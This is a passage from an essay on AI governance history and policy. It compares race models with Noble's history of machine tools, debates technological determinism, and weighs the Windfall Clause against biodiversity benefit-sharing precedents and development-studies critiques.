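The historian David Noble explained this by relations among firms and between capital and labour. The Air Force paid for large aircraft manufacturers' machines, but small workshops had no such funding. Managers also preferred programs written in an office, because a machinist who records the tape has some control over the pace of work. In *Forces of Production* (1984), Noble used the case to challenge the idea that technology develops independently of society.

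Hamilton (1997) describes four British projects of the mid-1950s to build automatic controllers for machine tools. The expected market failed to appear, and the firms abandoned all their early projects. This fits Noble's view that the Air Force created the American market, although the comparison is rough because British industry differed in other ways too.

Noble's book had a "distinctly polarized reception", according to an obituary by the Society for the History of Technology. In an exchange of letters with Fallows, Kuttner, who ran a tool and die company, objected that aerospace bureaucracies accounted for fewer than 10 per cent of installed machines. Most were in small workshops, where he thought they made the work more skilled. Fallows admired the history but found the claim that automation almost inevitably deskills workers much less persuasive.

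The Air Force also had a technical reason for its choice. It wanted jet aircraft parts with complicated curves, which a machinist could hardly cut by hand for a machine to record. So Noble can't show that record-playback would have won on equal terms, especially once computers became cheap. But he does show that one customer strongly influenced when numerical control arrived, what it cost and who could use it first.

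An adviser to the US government in 1949 who used a race model might have recommended merging the projects, as Armstrong and colleagues do for AI, because fewer teams usually make a race safer. A merger would have given even more influence to the largest customer and left fewer people working on alternatives. The model has no term for these drawbacks, because every team in it is building the same thing.

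An adviser who knew Noble's argument would have looked at the customer first. The Air Force could have funded both designs, or asked for a machine that a small workshop could afford. Governments also buy AI systems, and could pay more for designs that are easy for inspectors to check. If such designs left less to gain from cutting corners, the purchases would raise µ without any agreement between rivals. A merger might still be the right choice for AI, since a catastrophe is much more serious than an overpriced machine tool. But the adviser would have to weigh the lower risk against the loss of alternatives.

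### What designs do to the players

A design can redistribute power even if nobody intends it to. Langdon Winner's "Do Artifacts Have Politics?" (*Daedalus*, 1980) describes a tomato harvester that University of California researchers developed. It was so expensive that only large farms could use it profitably. The number of tomato growers in the state fell from about 4,000 in the early 1960s to about 600 in 1973. Winner didn't think anyone had plotted this. His more famous example, low bridges that supposedly kept buses and their poorer passengers away from a New York beach, is weaker because historians dispute the story.

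Winner also argued that some technologies favour particular political arrangements. Nuclear power needs central control and armed guards, while solar panels can work without either. Similarly, only a few companies can compete to build an AI model that needs a vast data centre, but millions of people can modify one that runs on a laptop, including some who want to misuse it. The number of teams is therefore partly a result of the design, although it is an input to race models.

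In *Power and Progress* (2023), the economists Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson asked what the players in a race want. They argued that companies can use new technology mainly to replace workers or to make them more productive, and that the choice depends on who has power. In the early decades of Britain's industrial revolution, most workers gained little. Wages rose later, once technology had created new kinds of work and workers had won more political influence.

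Taxes can also affect this choice. Suppose a worker earns $20 an hour and costs the company $25 including taxes, while a machine that does the same job costs $22 and is untaxed. The company saves $3 an hour by buying the machine, even though it costs $2 more than the worker's wage. A different tax could reverse the decision without any change in the technology. In the race model, every team wants the same prize, so a government can't change what the teams are trying to build.

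### Does competition leave a choice?

Cremer and Kemp make a broader accusation of technological determinism, the belief that technology follows its own course and society has to adapt. They say that leading texts on existential risk often treat dangerous technologies as if they arose naturally, without politics, and rarely examine what drives people to build them. They also note that the field is more willing to stop dangerous research in biology than in AI. They suspect that the field's determinism about AI reflects what its members want, because AI is central to their hopes for the future.

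One of the claims they criticize is Bostrom's "technological completion conjecture", which holds that if technological development doesn't stop, people will eventually obtain all important basic capabilities. The conjecture is weaker than it sounds because it covers only the long run, so it is compatible with a great deal of choice over what people build in the next fifty years.

Dafoe is a more difficult target for them, because he already knew this debate. He began his doctorate at Cornell, in a department prominent in the social study of technology, where he learned that "determinism" was mostly used as an insult. He defended a version of determinism in "On Technological Determinism" (2015), published two years after "Racing to the Precipice" and three years before his AI research agenda. Scholars who study decisions up close tend to find human choices, while those who study centuries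 tend to find patterns that nobody chose. Dafoe argued that both can be right at their own scale.

Dafoe called his explanation for the large patterns "military–economic adaptationism". A society can ignore a new technology at first, but if a rival adopts it and becomes richer or stronger, the society has to adopt it too or risk losing its resources to the rival. Eventually, most of the surviving societies have adopted the technology, as if the technology itself had forced them to. In a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, Dafoe said that technology merely opens the door and "it's military–economic competition that forces us through".

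His main example is Japan, whose rulers restricted firearms so severely that, in his account, the country lost the technology for roughly 200 years. Historians dispute how complete the loss was. In 1853, an American fleet with steamships and modern cannon arrived to open the country to trade, and within decades Japan had industrialised. Statistical work by the political scientists Helen Milner and Sondre Solstad supports the mechanism, finding that international competition affects how fast countries adopt technology and that governments' policies to promote adoption were related to worries about rising competition.

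Cremer and Kemp reply with cases in which people did not follow the supposedly inevitable path. In one, the United States used weather modification as a weapon in the Vietnam War, but a 1976 treaty against hostile uses seems to have curtailed further research. The weapon was of doubtful value, however, so giving it up is a weak test of a theory about technologies that bring a strong advantage.

In their other case, water mills were more reliable and efficient than coal-fired steam engines early in the industrial revolution. Factory owners chose steam because they could put the engines in towns, where many desperate people needed work. This shows that which technology wins can depend on how a society treats its workers, and not only on which machine works best. It doesn't refute Dafoe, since owners with cheap labour could also outcompete their rivals.

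Noble objected to such arguments more generally, because he thought that technologies had rarely faced rigorous natural selection and that people who spoke of the survival of the fittest were often siding with the powerful. A theory like Dafoe's becomes circular if its supporters call a technology "fit" merely because it survived. The Japanese example avoids this problem, because anyone could see the advantage of the American cannon before Japan changed course.

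Japan's experience also suggests that more restraint is possible than determinists usually allow. The country gave up a powerful weapon for 200 years while its rivals were far away, so restraint may depend on whether rivals can be kept from exploiting it. For AI, this is an argument for agreements that include every strong competitor and against expecting much from one country that stops alone, though it does not show that stopping is impossible.

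By the strict test, Dafoe's paper counts as rejection with reasons. Dotson (2015), who studied why citizens come to see some technologies as unavoidable, cited it the same year and described determinism as antidemocratic. Cremer and Kemp cite it for Dafoe's theory and for his statement that his colleagues largely dismissed determinism. Their charge is fairer when applied to texts that treat progress as unstoppable without giving a mechanism.

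In 2025, Dafoe answered the related complaint that talk of inevitable AI undermines people's agency by saying that people who want to change history need a realistic idea of where their efforts will have lasting effects. He supports speeding up protective technologies but warned that it is hard to find two paths that would both work, and harder to predict where each would lead. This is a good reason not to expect too much from steering µ. In the machine tool case, engineers could see two workable designs, but hardly anyone could have known the long-term effects of either.

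### Inventing first and using it best

What counts as winning the race matters as much as its direction. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding argued that countries gain power from a general-purpose technology, such as electricity or computing, mainly by spreading it throughout their economy. Germany led the world in chemicals in the late nineteenth century, but the United States became the stronger economy, partly because it trained many ordinary engineers and used new machinery in many industries.

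Suppose a technology raises the output of any firm that adopts it by 20 per cent. Country A has it first, and 2 per cent of its firms adopt it each year. Country B starts five years later, but 5 per cent of its firms adopt it each year. B overtakes A a little more than eight years after A starts. After 20 years, the technology has added 8 per cent to A's output and 15 per cent to B's.

Secrecy can slow the adoption of a technology even more than a lack of engineers can. In *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology*, Gabriel and Kasirzadeh (2026) describe the Chamberlens, a family of surgeons in London who invented obstetric forceps in the early 1600s and kept them secret for more than three generations. The family won its race by more than a century, but many mothers and babies died in that time. Forceps became standard only after another surgeon published a similar design in 1723. By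 contrast, Volvo let other manufacturers use its 1959 three-point seat belt without paying royalties, and the design spread quickly.

The early field did study this subject. Ding worked at GovAI and wrote *Engines of Power* with Dafoe, which found that electricity changed military power through a broad range of applications. Michael Horowitz's *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (2018), which examined AI designed for narrow tasks, had also drawn on research about military innovation.

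Ding's argument may not apply to the AI in "Racing to the Precipice". Armstrong and colleagues assumed that the first true AI would be so powerful that coming second would be worthless. If that AI could disable its rivals or quickly invent everything else, its owner wouldn't need thousands of engineers to spread it. But if AI improves step by step and companies take years to reorganise around it, a government that sacrifices safety to be six months ahead may gain very little. Much of the disagreement about racing is therefore about how long a lead lasts and what its owner can do with it.

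### Suppliers outside the race

A company or country can control a race without taking part in it. In "Weaponized Interdependence" (2019), Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman showed that global networks often depend on a few central hubs, and that governments with authority over a hub can use it to watch their rivals or cut them off. In 2012, for example, the payment messaging network SWIFT disconnected Iranian banks under Western pressure. The supply chain for advanced chips has similar chokepoints. One Dutch company, ASML, makes all the machines that print the chips' finest patterns, and since 2022 the United States has restricted sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China.

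A race model seems to favour such restrictions. The table shows the earlier two-team race with public information when the leader's government cuts off the other team's chips. In that race, the leader's safety level is the gap divided by the enmity (at most 1).

| Situation | Gap | Enmity | Leader's safety level | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the restriction | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 40% |
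| After it, if enmity stays the same | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% |
| After it, if enmity doubles | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 50% |

The restriction backfires if enmity rises above about 0.83. The gap may also shrink again, because a country that loses access to a hub has a strong reason to build its own, as Farrell and Newman warned. We can't tell from these figures whether the actual chip restrictions were wise, since nobody has measured the enmity between AI developers. But the figures show that changing one number in the model while assuming the others will stay the same can give the wrong answer.

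Modellers can reasonably defend their simplifications. Armstrong and colleagues listed several ways to refine their model, including different levels of enmity between teams, but wrote that the simple version was "enough to gain useful insights". A model that included every owner, customer and supplier would be too complicated to be useful. The simple one showed that information could be dangerous, which few people would have guessed, and later models improved on it because its assumptions were so clear. Noble's history is detailed, but it gives no formula for deciding when a merger does more harm than good.

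But the defence works better for explaining a race than for choosing a policy. The economist Robert Lucas made a similar point about economic forecasting in 1976, arguing that relationships that held under an old policy may not hold under a new one, because people change their behaviour in response. A modeller can safely treat enmity as fixed when studying the effect of luck, but not when studying sanctions, which may change it.

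### Owners with a stake in several teams

Race models also treat the teams as separate, but AI companies are linked by investments and cloud contracts. In January 2025, staff of the US Federal Trade Commission reported that Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI, and Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic, had given the cloud companies financial stakes and some rights to be consulted or to exercise control. The developers had to spend much of the money on their partner's cloud services. The staff also warned that the cloud companies might gain access to sensitive technical information. By October 2025, Microsoft owned about 27 per cent of OpenAI, and OpenAI had agreed to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services.

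The cloud market is concentrated. Britain's competition authority found in July 2025 that Amazon and Microsoft each received 30 to 40 per cent of British spending on cloud infrastructure. Competing developers may therefore depend on the same few suppliers, some of which also build competing models.

Shared ownership could make a race less dangerous. Court documents reported in March 2025 showed that Google owned 14 per cent of Anthropic, so Google would get part of the prize if Anthropic won. Bova and colleagues found that such profit sharing lowers the effective enmity. The effect of technical information passing through a cloud partner would be harder to predict, because the models differ on when knowing a rival's strength makes a race safer.

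The same ties also concentrate power. A cloud company with stakes in several developers can profit whichever of them wins, and it can influence what they build by deciding who gets computing power. Dafoe worried about this early on. His 80,000 Hours podcast episode lists "a more oligopolistic global market structure" among the risks of AI, even without any advance beyond the technology of the time. A regulator concerned only about racing might welcome ties that one concerned about concentrated power would want to break up.

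Some people would accept concentrated ownership if the owners shared the gains. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh argue that everyone has a moral claim to benefit materially from advanced technology, but they distinguish this from a right to a say in how it is governed. Noble's machinists could have received a share of the savings from numerical control and still had no say in how their machines worked.

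## Sharing AI's profits and the precedent in biodiversity law

The main proposal in early AI governance research for sharing the gains from AI would share money but leave control with the companies. *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues, 2020) suggested that AI companies promise to donate part of any extremely large future profits. The promise would be voluntary but legally binding once made. For decades, diplomats had been drafting comparable promises about seabed minerals, influenza viruses and the genes of plants and animals.

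### How the pledge works

O'Keefe and colleagues had in mind an unlikely future in which AI can do almost all human work and a handful of companies earn an enormous share of the world's income. Many people might then be unable to find work, and most governments would have no easy way to tax the profits. The Windfall Clause would spread some of the money across borders.

A fixed dollar threshold would go out of date in a fast-growing economy, so the clause compares a company's annual profits before tax with gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year. The rates rise in steps, as with income tax, and each applies only to the profits within its bracket.

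| Profits as a share of world output | Share of the profits in this bracket that the company donates |
|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | 0% |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | 20% |
| Above 10% | 50% |

O'Keefe and colleagues offered this schedule only as an illustration. In 2018, the oil company Saudi Aramco was the only firm above the lowest bracket, with profits of about 0.13 per cent of world output, compared with about 0.06 per cent for Apple. The researchers found no company in history that would have reached the 20 per cent rate.

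Their own example is a company that earns $5 trillion in 2060, when world output is $268 trillion (both in 2010 dollars). It owes:

- nothing on the first $268 billion;
- 1 per cent of the next $2,412 billion, or $24.12 billion;
- 20 per cent of the remaining $2,320 billion, or $464 billion.

The total is $488.12 billion, nearly 10 per cent of the company's profits. If 10 billion people shared it equally, each would get about $49 a year. The money could do a lot of good if it went to the poorest, but it would hardly compensate everyone who had lost a job, which is one of the purposes O'Keefe and colleagues give for the clause. They do say the clause would need other policies alongside it.

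For a company deciding whether to sign, the cost looks much smaller. If it had a 1 per cent chance in 2019 of earning such profits from 2060 onwards, and discounted future costs by 10 per cent a year, the pledge's expected cost would be about $649 million. That is some 60 per cent more than the largest corporate donor in the United States gave in 2015. In return, the company might gain goodwill from employees, customers and governments. O'Keefe and colleagues argue that directors could sign without breaching their duty to shareholders, because American courts should judge the decision by its expected cost at the time. They compare the pledge to the stock options that Facebook gave Mark Zuckerberg in 2005, which eventually brought him more than $5.3 billion before tax but were a reasonable reward when granted.

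The same arithmetic is a reason to get companies to sign early. If the company's chance of a windfall rose to 50 per cent, the expected cost would rise to about $32 billion, even if the profits were still 41 years away. O'Keefe and colleagues expected companies to become less willing to sign as a windfall became more realistic.

OpenAI's history suggests that they were right. In 2019, the company capped its first investors' returns at 100 times their investment and promised anything above the cap to its non-profit parent. O'Keefe and colleagues cited this as a precedent, and disclosed that O'Keefe worked at OpenAI and that the company had helped to fund their report. In October 2025, when OpenAI was far more valuable, it replaced the cap with ordinary shares. The non-profit received a valuable stake of about 26 per cent but lost its claim to everything above the cap.

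O'Keefe and colleagues raised most of the obvious objections themselves. A company might move its profits to a subsidiary, so the contract should bind the parent and count every subsidiary's earnings. Investors might prefer a rival that hadn't signed, which would put the more public-spirited company at a disadvantage. The company could reduce this problem by donating shares instead of cash and giving new investors a prior claim on the profits. Enforcing the contract against a company with trillions of dollars and the world's best AI seems harder. They suggest, among other things, giving the recipients access to any AI that would help the company in court, but admit that no contract can fully solve the problem.

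Many people would tax the profits instead, and *The Windfall Clause*, a shorter conference paper by O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues (2019), accepted that taxation might be better overall. But a single company can sign a pledge to share its profits without waiting for a political majority, and a national tax would mostly benefit the country that collected it.

### Precedents cited and missed

The 2020 report has a section on precedents from corporate giving, public policy and personal philanthropy. They include Norway's oil fund, then worth over $1 trillion, and the Giving Pledge, in which billionaires promise to give away more than half of their wealth. Some American local governments that subsidise a sports stadium also take a share if the owner later sells the team at a large profit, under a contract term that lawyers already called a windfall clause.

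An odd precedent is Union Minière, a mining company in the Belgian Congo that made huge profits from uranium for the first atomic bombs. In 1946, worried about criticism and nationalisation, it offered the colonial government money for social welfare. The governor declined because he didn't want to draw attention to the size of the profits.

Most of these precedents are gifts or arrangements within one country. In their text and its 385 endnotes, O'Keefe and colleagues don't mention three attempts to divide the gains from new technology between countries: the deep seabed regime, the sharing of influenza viruses, and access and benefit-sharing (ABS). ABS is the rule in biodiversity law that users of genetic resources obtain consent and share the gains with the providing country.

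The seabed regime is the closest match. In the 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, governments declared the minerals of the deep ocean floor the common heritage of mankind and set payments for a mining industry that did not yet exist. Under one option, a company would have paid 35 per cent of its net proceeds from mining while its returns were low, and up to 70 per cent once they were high. After the United States and other industrial countries objected to the mining rules, a 1994 agreement dropped the payment schedule, along with a duty to transfer technology to poorer countries. At the end of 2025, governments were still negotiating new rates, and nobody had begun commercial mining.

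The influenza agreement came about because Indonesia stopped sending samples of a dangerous bird flu virus to laboratories working with the World Health Organization (WHO) around the start of 2007. Indonesia had learned that an Australian company had used an Indonesian strain to develop a vaccine that Indonesians might not be able to afford. In 2011, WHO members agreed that companies using the laboratory network would pay half of its running costs. Vaccine makers would also promise to donate some of their production in the next influenza pandemic or sell it at affordable prices. Like the Windfall Clause, this promise costs little unless a rare event happens. The agreement covered only influenza, so it did not apply to COVID-19.

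By the strict test, the Windfall Clause reinvents the central idea of the 1982 seabed terms, a commitment to pay a rising share of a future industry's profits for everyone's benefit. Its voluntary form and its comparison of profits with world output are new. O'Keefe and colleagues acknowledged that the proposal drew heavily on existing practices, but they missed some useful evidence. They worried that a company might break its promise after becoming rich, but the seabed negotiations show that powerful countries can get such terms removed before anyone has made a profit.

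### Consent, terms and payment

ABS has a longer record of actual deals. Until the 1990s, researchers and companies generally treated wild plants, animals and microbes as free for anyone to use. The Convention on Biological Diversity, which governments adopted in 1992, recognised each country's right to control access to its genetic resources. The Nagoya Protocol of 2010 added detailed rules. A typical case has four steps:

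1. Consent: a company that wants to study a plant asks the country's government. It may also need the agreement of an indigenous or local community whose resources or knowledge it will use.
2. Negotiated terms: the two sides sign a contract on what the company may do and what it will give in return. This can be a fee, a royalty, or something other than money, such as training or joint research.
3. Checks: the providing country issues a permit. The country where the company does its research must have a way of checking that the company obtained consent and agreed terms.
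4. Payment: the company pays as the contract requires, often only if it reaches a stage such as a successful trial or a sale.

A South African case from before the Protocol shows how the last step can fail. The San people had long eaten a succulent called hoodia to suppress hunger. In the 1990s, a state research council patented the plant's active ingredients without asking the San, and licensed the patent to a company that hoped to make a diet product. After public criticism, the council agreed in 2003 to give the San 8 per cent of the milestone payments it received and 6 per cent of its royalties. But Unilever, which was developing hoodia for diet foods, abandoned the project in 2008, and the San never received large royalties.

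Large payments have been rare under access and benefit-sharing rules, partly because most natural samples never lead to a profitable product, and partly because a company can often avoid a difficult negotiation by using an old museum collection or a similar species from another country. The United States, home to many of the largest biotechnology companies, never ratified the Convention on Biological Diversity.

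### A common fund for genetic data

Genetic sequencing weakened the system further. A company can now download a plant's sequence from a public database without visiting the country or asking anyone. One product may also depend on comparing thousands of sequences from dozens of countries, so separate contracts would be unworkable.

In 2022, the Convention's members therefore agreed to create a common fund, and in 2024 they settled its main terms in Cali, Colombia. Larger companies that benefit from genetic data should pay 1 per cent of their profits or 0.1 per cent of their revenue. The listed industries include medicines, cosmetics, plant breeding, and AI services that use genetic data. At least half of the money is meant for indigenous peoples and local communities. The rates are indicative, and companies don't have to pay unless their own governments require it. The British start-up TierraViva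 AI made the first contribution, $1,000, in 2025.

The next table compares the Cali Fund's rate on profits with the Windfall Clause, assuming that world output is $100 trillion.

| Annual profits | Cali Fund, at 1% of profits | Windfall Clause |
|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | $0.1 billion | 0 |
| $100 billion | $1 billion | 0 |
| $1 trillion | $10 billion | $9 billion |
| $2 trillion | $20 billion | $209 billion |

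The Cali Fund would collect more from any company with profits below about $1 trillion, and the Windfall Clause would collect far more above that. So the clause is better suited to the extreme case that worried O'Keefe and colleagues, but it would give nothing to people who lose their jobs to AI while companies' profits are large but not extreme.

Waiting also leaves less time to practise. O'Keefe and colleagues included the 1 per cent bracket partly so that companies would get used to paying, and distributors would learn to spend the money well, before the sums became enormous. But no technology company's profits had reached that bracket when they wrote. Starting at the Cali Fund's threshold would give both more practice, though it would also make signing more expensive and might put companies off. O'Keefe and colleagues noted the same trade-off when they discussed a rival proposal for a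 public fund that would buy shares in AI companies straight away.

The Windfall Clause legally binds only companies that volunteer, while the Cali Fund covers whole industries but cannot force anyone to pay. Governments have agreed on who receives the Cali Fund's money. O'Keefe and colleagues left open who would receive money under the Windfall Clause and sketched three possibilities: experts who fund the most effective projects, a trust with every living person as an equal beneficiary, and a fund that uses AI to pursue the UN's development goals.

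### What a country can refuse

Access and benefit-sharing (ABS) was designed for countries that can withhold a resource. If a useful plant grows in only one country, the government can refuse a company access until it gets better terms. Indonesia had similar power over its virus samples, at least until the same strain appeared elsewhere.

Most countries have little that AI companies need their permission to use. Companies have already copied much of the public web to train their models, usually without asking, and nobody can take those copies back. In this respect, training data is more like genetic data than like a rare plant. The Cali Fund is therefore a better precedent than the older contracts, but its first contribution shows that requests may raise little money unless a law requires companies to pay.

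Governments can still refuse access to their markets, but this often hurts them more than the company. If a country provides 1 per cent of an AI company's revenue, banning the company's products would cost the company that 1 per cent but cut off all of the country's citizens. Thirty such countries acting together could make a much stronger threat, but each would be tempted to make a separate deal.

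The analogy with biodiversity law works best for data that companies can't find online, such as medical records or recordings of a language that few people write down. A community could consent, negotiate terms and receive a share of the revenue, as under access and benefit-sharing (ABS) rules. This might protect the community and bring in some money, but it would not give the community a large share of AI's profits unless companies badly needed the data.

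The Windfall Clause doesn't depend on the beneficiaries having bargaining power, because companies would sign it for their own reasons. That makes it easier to start, but it leaves the beneficiaries with no influence over whether a company signs.

### GovAI's second attempt and its critics

GovAI returned to the subject five years later in *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025), which considers much more than profits. The paper defines benefit sharing as efforts to support and speed up international access to AI's economic or wider social benefits. Governments and companies could share money, access to finished systems, or the resources for building AI, such as computing power, data and skilled people.

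Of these options, money is the most flexible, because people can spend it on things unrelated to AI. Access to a finished system avoids the cost of developing one, but can still be too expensive. In January 2025, a ChatGPT Plus subscription cost $20 a month everywhere, which was at least a fifth of the average income in low-income countries. Cheaper subscriptions would not help the third of the world's population without reliable internet access. Sharing computing power could let local engineers build systems in their own languages, but they would also need data and training. The option closest to access and benefit-sharing is a public data trust, which would license data to AI developers and receive a percentage of the revenue.

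Dennis and colleagues identify three motives for sharing: economic development, a country's ability to choose and regulate its own technology, and the geopolitical interests of the countries that lead in AI. These motives can conflict. If the United States lends computing power through the cloud, it can increase the supply when a project grows, but it can also cut off access during a dispute. A country that relied on the supply might then be worse off than if it had never received any.

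They also suggest a bargain in which countries get access to AI's benefits in return for following international safety rules. Their model is Atoms for Peace, the American programme that offered help with civilian nuclear technology while trying to limit the spread of weapons. This would give other countries something to trade, but some would have more to offer than others. A country that might build dangerous AI, or that makes parts for advanced chips, can make a valuable promise. A country that could do neither gives up very little by promising restraint, so a leading country has little reason to share AI's benefits in return.

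Dennis and colleagues, citing a model by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, note that sharing could even make a race worse, because a lagging country may decide to compete if shared technology helps it catch up. They therefore recommend starting with low-risk measures, such as digital infrastructure and AI tools for development goals, while governments discuss more ambitious plans in a forum that includes poorer countries.

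Wiaterek and Snoeij (2025), in *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing*, think that AI benefit-sharing is more likely to reinforce the existing concentration of power than to reduce it. They object to both main words in GovAI's definition. "Sharing" can conceal dependence on the giver, a concern familiar from research on foreign aid, and "benefits" can conceal that some of the wealth came from the recipients' own resources. They also note that poorer countries have rarely received pandemic products or other benefits in exchange for their genetic resources, and have gained little from space technology despite the UN's call for space exploration to benefit all humankind.

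The hoodia case and the Cali Fund's first contribution fit Wiaterek and Snoeij's view of the past, although the influenza agreement shows that a poorer country can sometimes win concessions. Their argument is less decisive as a criticism of GovAI's report, because Dennis and colleagues had already warned that powerful countries might use benefit sharing for coercion or break their promises. The main disagreement is over whether to start from the interests of the leading countries. Dennis and colleagues treat those interests as one possible reason to share, while Wiaterek and Snoeij fear that plans built around them will leave everyone else dependent on the United States or China.

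Wiaterek and Snoeij would rather look for countries with enough bargaining power to make demands. Their main candidate is India, which they describe as the largest open market for the big technology companies and the second-largest market for OpenAI. India might be able to insist on access to the best models and on help with building its own. It is less clear whether other countries would gain. India could accept a good offer for itself and leave its neighbours with nothing, as a country with a valuable plant can under ABS. Wiaterek and Snoeij therefore also ask what a coordinated effort by many countries would look like. The Cali negotiators faced a similar problem with genetic data, and agreed on a common fund but not on an obligation to pay into it.

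## Development studies and the countries left out of early agendas

Even if a generous fund shared AI's profits, poorer countries would still have to turn money and software into something useful. Development scholars have worked on that problem since the 1940s. Early AI governance researchers often wrote that AI should benefit everyone, but wrote little about how poorer countries would use it or who would represent them.

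### What the early texts contain

Dafoe did mention these countries in his 2018 agenda. He expected AI to increase inequality between people, and probably between countries. He wrote that countries without AI industries feared missing the most rewarding part of the global value chain, the steps companies take to turn raw materials into products they can sell. His footnote cites a 2017 article by Steven Weber, which applies development economics from the 1940s and 1950s to flows of data. He also asked whether countries might compete to cut taxes on AI companies, and whether a global tax agreement could stop them.

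Dafoe did cite some development research, but his next sentence turns to American and European worries about China, and his chapters on politics and ideal governance name no country in Africa, Latin America or South Asia. They don't cover where a country that imports AI would find the engineers and trained officials to use it, or how its government would get a say in the rules. By the strict test, those questions are omissions. He had limited his agenda to extreme risks, which he thought were often more urgent and which markets were less likely to address. That explains much of the gap, though he counted inequality among the problems that made AI governance important.

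In one passage, Dafoe even wrote that if an AI race is likely, and close races are the most dangerous, it would arguably be better for the leaders to stop their capabilities from spreading. He didn't discuss how this would harm countries that were not racing.

Two other early texts held that everyone should share in AI's benefits. The Asilomar principles, from a 2017 Future of Life Institute conference, include one on sharing AI's benefits and another on sharing the prosperity it creates. Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn proposed in 2018 that everyone alive when superintelligent AI arrives should get some of the benefit, as compensation for the risk. Both texts set out aims but don't specify what people would need before they could use their share.

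### Why imported technology often disappoints

Dependency theory began in 1950, when the economists Raúl Prebisch and Hans Singer separately argued that the prices of raw materials tend to fall relative to those of manufactured goods. If a country can buy a tractor with 100 sacks of coffee, and the relative price of coffee falls by 1 per cent a year, the same tractor costs 165 sacks after 50 years. Later writers such as Andre Gunder Frank went further, arguing that trade with rich countries kept other countries poor.

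South Korea is hard to reconcile with Frank's version. Hyundai began in 1968 by assembling Ford cars, then licensed engine designs from Mitsubishi, and launched its own engine in 1991. It depended on foreign technology for two decades, but used that time to train engineers while the government kept most imported cars out.

In 1990, Wesley Cohen and Daniel Levinthal, who studied how firms innovate, gave the name "absorptive capacity" to the kind of ability Hyundai had. It means a firm's ability to recognise useful outside knowledge, take it in and apply it, and it depends heavily on what the firm's people already know. Development scholars apply the term to whole countries, including their schools and public institutions.

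In one expensive example, Peru's government distributed more than 800,000 cheap laptops to schoolchildren under the One Laptop per Child programme. Julián Cristia and colleagues ran a randomised trial in 319 rural primary schools. The programme raised the number of computers per pupil from 0.12 to 1.18, but after about 15 months the pupils were no better at maths or reading. A later study, which covered 531 schools and ten years of records, also found no improvement in academic performance. Pupils had learned to use computers, but their teachers had not become more skilled with them, despite some training, and rarely used them in class.

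Mobile phones did much better on the coast of Kerala, in southern India. Before they arrived, fishermen landed their catch without knowing the prices at other beaches, and threw away 5 to 8 per cent of it for lack of buyers. The economist Robert Jensen found in 2007 that phones almost eliminated this waste, raised fishermen's profits by about 8 per cent and cut the price of fish by about 4 per cent. The fishermen already had boats and several markets within reach, so they needed only the price information that phones gave them, whereas the Peruvian schools lacked more than laptops.

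The wider record of technology transfer is similarly mixed. New varieties of wheat and rice greatly increased harvests in Asia and Latin America from the 1960s. Many varieties brought from those regions grew poorly in sub-Saharan Africa, where farmers gained much less until breeders developed crops for local conditions.

Economists also disagree about aid. Craig Burnside and David Dollar found in 2000 that aid increased growth in countries with good economic policies, but the result disappeared when William Easterly and two colleagues added more data. Some programmes, such as the eradication of smallpox, were still enormous successes.

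After projects failed, many development agencies began asking local people to help plan later ones. In 2013, the World Bank economists Ghazala Mansuri and Vijayendra Rao reviewed almost 500 studies of such efforts. They found that participants tended to be richer, better educated and better connected than their neighbours. The organisers usually still controlled the budget and chose which questions could be discussed, so high attendance did not necessarily give local people more power.

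### Four answers to exclusion

*Decolonial AI* (Mohamed, Png and Isaac, 2020), which two DeepMind researchers co-wrote, examines AI through the history of colonialism. It describes dependency theory only briefly, and warns that dividing the world into a powerful centre and a weak periphery can oversimplify it. Its main concept is coloniality, the patterns of power that survive the end of colonial rule. For example, the British consultancy Cambridge Analytica tested election tools in Nigeria and Kenya, partly because data protection laws were weaker there than in Britain. Mohamed and colleagues ask why the company's methods attracted international attention only after they began to affect Western democracies.

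Mohamed and colleagues also criticise the Asilomar principles for focusing on autonomous weapons and the safety of very advanced AI. This is not quite fair, because two of the principles are about sharing AI's benefits. But they are right that the principles don't address whose values would count, or the unequal power of the people who would share those benefits.

*At the Tensions of South and North* (Png, 2022) focuses on governing institutions. By then, many of them were promising to include the Global South, a loose term for poorer and formerly colonised countries. According to the Carnegie Endowment, a 2020 count found 214 initiatives on AI ethics, governance and social good, 58 per cent of them from Europe and North America. Png gives the same percentage and puts Africa's share at 1.4 per cent, which would be three initiatives.

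Png doubts that more invitations would solve this because of the "paradox of participation," in which institutions can include people while continuing to harm them. The phrase comes from development studies, where Frances Cleaver used a version of it in 1999, so Png's account does draw on that literature. Png would have people from the South challenge unfair procedures, provide expertise on harm, and offer other ways to govern.

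Governments can't always fill these roles for their citizens. Png describes how the Nubian Rights Forum and the Kenya Human Rights Commission challenged Kenya's national identity system in court. Giving Kenya's government a seat at an international summit would not have helped these groups.

In *Voice and Access in AI*, Adan, Trager and colleagues (2024) were more willing to bargain with the leading states. They wanted poorer countries to have more influence over AI and better access to it, but also wanted to meet those states' security and commercial concerns. They considered options from building models at home to using foreign models under controlled conditions. Chinasa Okolo, one of the co-authors, later wrote a broader survey with Mubarak Raji, *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (2026). They emphasise education, infrastructure and regional cooperation, and want these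 countries to help originate agreements instead of signing finished ones.

The differences are easier to see in an example. Suppose a government wants to use a foreign company's AI system in rural clinics.

- Okolo and Raji would look first at basic capacity. Only 27 per cent of people in low-income countries have internet access, and somebody has to train the officials who will regulate the system.
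- Adan and colleagues would look for terms of access that include safety assurances for the country where the system was built.
- Png would ask whether patients and health workers had the power to change the project or reject it.
- Mohamed and colleagues would want the developers to design the system with those communities from the start, and to question their own assumptions as they worked.

A government could follow all this advice at the same time, until the other country refused access on security grounds. Adan and colleagues would then look for a compromise both sides could accept, while Png would challenge the arrangement that let one country decide.

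### The case for starting with the leaders

Researchers who thought very powerful AI was close had a good reason to study the leading countries first. If only three companies, in two countries, could build an AI system capable of causing a catastrophe, laws in those two countries would cover every such system. Bringing in 190 other governments could add years of negotiation without making anyone safer, and giving them the technology could add competitors to the race.

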